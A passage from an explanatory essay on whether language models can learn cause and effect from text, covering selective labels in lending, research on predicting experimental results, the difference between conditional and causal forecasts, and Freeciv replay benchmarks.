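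In schools, the argument holds for some practices. Štefánik and colleagues cite a randomized trial in 37 primary schools, in which a programme that taught clear rules of behaviour and rewarded pupils for following them reduced behaviour problems. In a Pittsburgh trial, restorative practices, in which pupils repair the harm they have caused, reduced suspensions but had mixed effects on achievement and school climate. There is little causal evidence from classrooms on nonviolent communication, another method the experts drew on. Even good trials of a programme measure only its average effect across many pupils, so a teacher may not be able to tell from them whether one conversation with one pupil will have a lasting effect.

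In business strategy, sounding like an expert is weaker evidence that advice works. Advertising and price cuts are standard suggestions, and they may be what hurt the weaker Kenyan businesses. The professional style of a market-entry memo mostly reflects what directors expect to read, though parts of the memo can rest on tested knowledge. For example, an engineer may base the warehouse cost estimate on the final bills for dozens of similar buildings.

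Some professional decisions also depend on value judgments that outcomes can't settle. Under Polish rules, a person qualifies for constant help if they can't meet their "basic life needs" alone. Wodziński and colleagues found that the models and the physicians mostly took this to mean survival and self-care, giving less weight to communication and social needs. The models and physicians granted help less often than the psychologists did. Tracking the applicants could show how they fared with and without help, but not whether having someone to talk to is a basic need.

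## Can text teach what an action would cause?

To judge a decision, we need to compare its result with what the alternative would have produced, but even a complete archive of outcomes would contain only the result of the option chosen.

Banks face a version of this problem, which researchers call selective labels. A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank approves 600, and 90% of those repay. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have repaid, so the repayment rate if all 1,000 had received loans could be anything from 54% to 94%.

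The bank's files don't show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, and not knowing can be expensive. If the bank earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €4,000 on a default, lending makes money when more than 80% of borrowers repay. If 85% of the refused applicants would have repaid, the bank gives up an average of €250 with each refusal. If only 60% would have, it saves an average of €1,000.

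The files are also a one-sided test of any model trained on them. The bank can check whether people the model would have refused repaid their loans, but only if the bank approved them, and it has no repayment records for people it refused and the model would have approved. A model that lends too freely can therefore look excellent on past loans.

The bank could fill the gap by lending to 100 of the refused applicants, chosen at random. The standard error of their repayment rate would be less than five percentage points, small enough to tell 60% from 85%. If the true rate is 60%, the experiment would cost the bank about €100,000.

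A doctor knows less than the bank, which knows that an applicant without a loan can't default on it. The doctor doesn't know whether a patient who recovered after taking a drug would have recovered without it, or whether a patient who died without the drug would have survived with it.

### Text that reports experiments

A model may not need to run experiments if other people have run them and written down the results. A report of a randomized trial gives a drug's effect compared with a placebo, and a textbook passes on the conclusion. In the earlier example of two worlds with the same doctors' notes, one published study was enough to tell the worlds apart. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that reading about an experiment doesn't turn its results into correlations.

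They also tested whether a model could learn how to experiment by studying someone else's experiments. They trained a small neural network to imitate an expert in a game with five variables, A to E, joined by causal links that changed in every round. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. It then used the results to make one variable as large as possible.

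In the training rounds, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test rounds, changing D was the best way to raise E. The network ran the experiments, found the link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simpler strategies, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had given the highest value. In another version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant. The network learned to test only those five, even when the cue marked a combination it had never encountered.

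The network learned all this by imitation, but Lampinen and colleagues found that it had to be able to change the variables during the test, not just watch them. It also learned from an expert who experimented systematically, and most archives of business decisions contain nothing like that. For the market-entry memo, such training might teach a model to recommend a three-month trial in one town, but somebody would still have to run it.

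Explanations helped when the examples were ambiguous. In another game, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the examples couldn't show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and those trained with explanations mentioning texture chose by texture. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a written version of a related game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It could identify by experiment which feature mattered, even when that feature had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the four examples it was given included explanations or written reasoning.

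How safe it is to learn from explanations depends on how accurate they are. The New York physician who spread typhoid with his unwashed hands could have sincerely described his diagnostic method, and a model trained on that description would have learned the wrong cause.

### When a decision and its result are in different documents

A 2023 memo may propose closing a shop, and a newspaper may report the closure in 2026. To learn from the pair, a model has to connect two texts that it probably saw at different points in its training.

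Models can sometimes infer a fact from evidence spread across many training documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a language model on documents that each gave the distance between an unnamed city and a known one. The model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris. Another model, trained on the results of single coin flips, could report whether the coin was biased, which resembles learning a success rate from many scattered reports. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

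Balesni, Korbak and Evans found a sharper limit in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024). Models that learned two invented facts from separate documents combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning. Writing out the intermediate fact also helped in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, so they may avoid much of this limit.

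Reasoning can't help a model match a memo with its result if the documents share nothing that identifies the venture, as when the memo uses a code name and the newspaper uses the brand name. Even a model that matches every memo with its result learns only about the options that companies chose.

### Predicting experiments

If text teaches models about causes, they should predict the results of experiments they haven't read about. Randomized experiments are a good test because they assign an action to people at random and measure its effect.

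Language models had an early success in neuroscience. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used a test called BrainBench, in which the task is to tell a real research abstract from a version with an altered result. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which reused part of the test, language models beat the 171 neuroscientists who took part by a large margin. But a finished abstract may contain small clues that fit only the real result, which someone deciding whether to run an experiment would not have.

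Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered American survey experiments. They asked it to answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition, and calculated the predicted effects from the differences between conditions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, matching or beating human forecasters. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, though the predictions tended to exaggerate the size of effects. Survey experiments are also close to what a language model already does, since participants read a text and answer questions about it.

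*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) covered a wider range of interventions. Vivalt gave models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of which were randomized, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The table shows the results for studies first made public since May 2026. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome, and the last column covers only studies with a known sampling error.

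| Forecast | Mean squared error | Same, after subtracting the studies' own sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| No effect in any study | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations, or less than one point on a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Five of the six models were also well calibrated. The ranges they gave as having an 80% chance of containing the result did contain it between 75% and 83% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard an effect was to predict.

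Vivalt took thorough precautions against leakage. The models had no web access, and she looked for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and CVs. She also asked the models whether they recognised any results, and they recognised some from papers she had already excluded. When she removed the papers that a model had forecast best, up to half the sample, the model still beat the average of the other papers.

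The evidence has two main weaknesses. The results in the table come from only 21 papers, and well-documented studies may be easier to predict. Vivalt also didn't ask people to forecast the same results, so the study doesn't show whether the models predict them better than economists do.

The results are less favourable in natural science. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, using papers published after March 2025 to keep the answers out of the training data. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. Many questions asked for a number or a written answer, so guessing would score below 50%.

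The experts were far better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment to about 80% on those they thought highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they judged the result to be. A laboratory could therefore act on the experts' most confident predictions but not on the models'. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old, and Vivalt's results suggest that newer ones may judge their own uncertainty better, at least in economics.

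Background knowledge chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, but background the models wrote themselves often lowered it. The models evidently had trouble picking out what mattered from what they had read.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. Its leakage check also shows how hard it is to rule out that a model remembered a result. An AI checker rejected an answer only if the answer named a method that was first released after the model's cutoff and that the model could not have invented independently, so a remembered number would have passed.

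Some AI experiments take so few resources that researchers can run new ones just to test a model's predictions, which removes most of the worry that the results leaked into its training data. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) took working programs for eight data-science tasks and had language models propose 288 changes. They made each change, measured the new score and asked five models to predict it. The new program differed from the old one only by that change, so the difference in score was the effect of the change.

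Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions. It got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the actual effects. By the formula given earlier for an overseer choosing among plans, picking the change it rated highest from a list would deliver about 70% of the gain from picking the best one. Results varied widely between tasks, and every model underestimated large effects. For an improvement of two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. The study included no human forecasters.

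*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compares a model with human experts at predicting the results of AI research, and the model did better. The model also worked on unpublished ideas, although it may have relied partly on spurious features. But it was fine-tuned on the results of earlier research, so its success is better evidence for training on outcomes than for learning from ordinary text.

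### Ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts

People who ask for advice usually ask about their own case, which no trial has tested. They want to know what will happen if they do something, and that question has two easily confused meanings.

Alexander explains the difference with an example about elections. In 2025, an ordinary forecasting question might have been whether the American economy would be bad in 2027. A conditional question is how likely a bad economy is if the Democrats win in 2026. A causal question is whether a Democratic win would make the economy worse. The last two can have different answers because voters may turn to the Democrats when the economy is already weak, and it may stay weak.

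Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is weak before the election. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% of the time otherwise. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 60% chance of being bad a year later, and a healthy one has a 10% chance.

| Question | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 30% |
| Conditional forecast if the Democrats win | 39% |
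| Conditional forecast if the Republicans win | 19% |
| Causal forecast for a Democratic win | 30% |
| Causal forecast for a Republican win | 30% |

The conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who took the gap of 20 points for the effect of the election would be wrong, since the winner makes no difference here. A Democratic win is a sign of a weak economy, and it raises the chance that the economy was already weak from 40% to 57%. The causal forecast keeps that chance at 40%:

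$$P(\text{bad} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{Democrats win})) = 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.30.$$

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62% if the United States passed a pause on training advanced AI by the end of 2026, and at 8% otherwise. The model gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that only a severe shock could get it through so quickly. It did not expect the pause itself to cause disasters. A senator who saw only the two numbers might have voted against the pause for fear of causing a disaster.

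Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that it tested models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. He gives no figures. The experts he consulted expect gradual improvement and think models still trail the best superforecasters on such questions, but they declined to guess whether models were better or worse than an average smart person. The Institute is preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.

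### Attempts to get causal answers

One remedy is to build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the election example, a forecaster could estimate the chance of a bad economy for each combination of winner and starting economy, then average the estimates for each winner, weighted by how likely each starting economy is. Ten yes-or-no background factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for a model. The method works only if the list includes every factor that affects both the choice and the result. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but doesn't know of any study of how well it works.

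FutureSearch takes a less formal approach. It tells its forecaster to imagine advising one person who has explained the situation, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. These conditions discourage the model from speculating about what kind of world would lead to the decision. They suit a foundation deciding on a grant but not a vote in Congress, and the company says it has not fixed its example about the pause. FutureSearch sells the service, and its evidence that the approach works is that the reasoning looks like a good human adviser's. We can't tell from its record on ordinary questions whether its causal answers are right.

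### Why observed outcomes don't close the gap

More training on resolved questions would not correct the mistake in the election example. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who says 39% when the Democrats win and 19% when they lose, because those are the true frequencies. The model would become very good at answering the conditional question, but its answers would still mislead a user who wanted the causal answer.

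Only one party wins, so only one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that a forecast can influence which action people take, and therefore which part of the forecast they can check. Suppose a model forecasts a 5% chance of success for a company entering a new market when the true chance is 60%. The company stays out, so no result exposes the error. If the model had forecast 95%, the company would have entered, and enough such ventures would have revealed the overestimate. Training on the results of followed advice can therefore leave a model too pessimistic about whatever it advises against.

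Random choice removes the first problem. If a coin decided the election, the economy would be weak beforehand 40% of the time whichever party won, and both conditional forecasts would be 30%. The model would then learn the causal answer from the same training and scoring rule. Random choice would also produce results for options that the model or the company would have rejected, as the bank's 100 random loans do.

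Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on 2.9 million answers from people in 210 past experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). For studies that were not in the training data, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of people's answers than the same model's predictions before finetuning.

However, matching people's answers is easier than predicting an effect. Suppose 60% of one group supports a policy, and 64% of another group does after reading a message. A model that predicts 62% for both groups is within two points each time but misses the four-point effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the same point.

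Very few studies test whether a model can predict how people will respond to an AI system's actions, which is what an adviser needs to know. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) reviewed 113 works and found only two that directly scored such predictions, both of which assigned the system's actions at random.

### Replaying a game

In a computer game, a player can see both results of a choice by saving the game and playing on from the same point with and without one change. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts.

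*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast later turns. It then switched one civilization's government to a republic, or added 500 gold to its treasury, and told the models about the change. On average, this information brought the forecasts of all nine models in the main comparison closer to what happened in the altered games.

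In a separate, less reassuring check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a meaningless one, and 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic. The content of the change clearly affected the model's forecasts, but it made them much worse. The researchers present these trials as demonstrations, and they have not yet released the conditional questions needed for the full comparison.

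*CivWorldBench*, which also uses Freeciv, provides a larger test. It compares the effect a model predicts for a change with the difference between the altered and unaltered games. Its measure of size is

$$1 - \frac{\sum |\text{predicted effect} - \text{actual effect}|}{\sum |\text{actual effect}|}.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 points and a model predicts 25, the model scores −0.5, so a large enough overestimate scores worse than predicting no effect. In the table, a forecasting score of 0 means the model did no better than extending the current trend, and a direction score of 0 means it did no better than guessing.

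| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasting | Direction of effects | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | +0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.92 | +0.39 |

GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at ordinary forecasting of quantities but only middling or worse at predicting the direction of effects. All eleven scored below zero at predicting the size of effects in this setting. Chance differences between two runs of the game lower the highest achievable score, but they don't explain the negative scores, since a model could have scored zero by predicting no effect. The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after placebo edits, which had little or no relevant effect, as after real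 ones.

The manual contained the rules of the game and regularities from 447 other games. With it and some tools, GPT-5.6 Sol went from the third-worst score on direction among the models in the table to a score far better than any in the table. Its reaction to placebos fell to about a seventh of its reaction to real changes. This is good evidence that a model can use written causal knowledge when given the right text. But people had to extract the regularities from recorded games.

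The same study gives some evidence that causal skill matters for advice. Another model played the game and received suggestions from four advisers. Kimi K3 forecast better overall than Opus 5 or Sol, but its advice lowered the player's average score by 0.66 points compared with plans the player had reviewed alone. Opus 5's advice raised the score by 1.28 points and Sol's by 1.40. With only four advisers, the pattern could be a coincidence.

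Replays can also supply better training labels. Lee and colleagues suggest continuing the same game many times with different random events and scoring a forecast against how often the predicted event happened. Using 100 replays would cut the label's average squared error to a hundredth of a single outcome's, as would averaging the outcomes of 100 similar events.

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) used finished Freeciv games to train a small language model to judge which of two positions would lead to the higher final score, then used the model's preferences as a reward for training a player. For some of the labels, the game's own computer players played saved positions to the end. The researchers used only pairs whose results differed by more than twice the standard error, which limited how many of the 10,800 comparisons depended on lucky endings. Even these labels depend on who makes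 the later decisions, because a position that suits the computer players may not suit a player with a different style.

Freeciv can be replayed because programmers wrote all its rules. Nobody has such rules for a regional grocery market, and a simulator built from market-entry memos would reproduce the optimism in them. A chain with forty candidate towns could instead open branches in twenty of them, chosen at random, and compare its total profits there with its total profits in the other twenty. A company that enters a single new country has only one result and nothing to compare it with.
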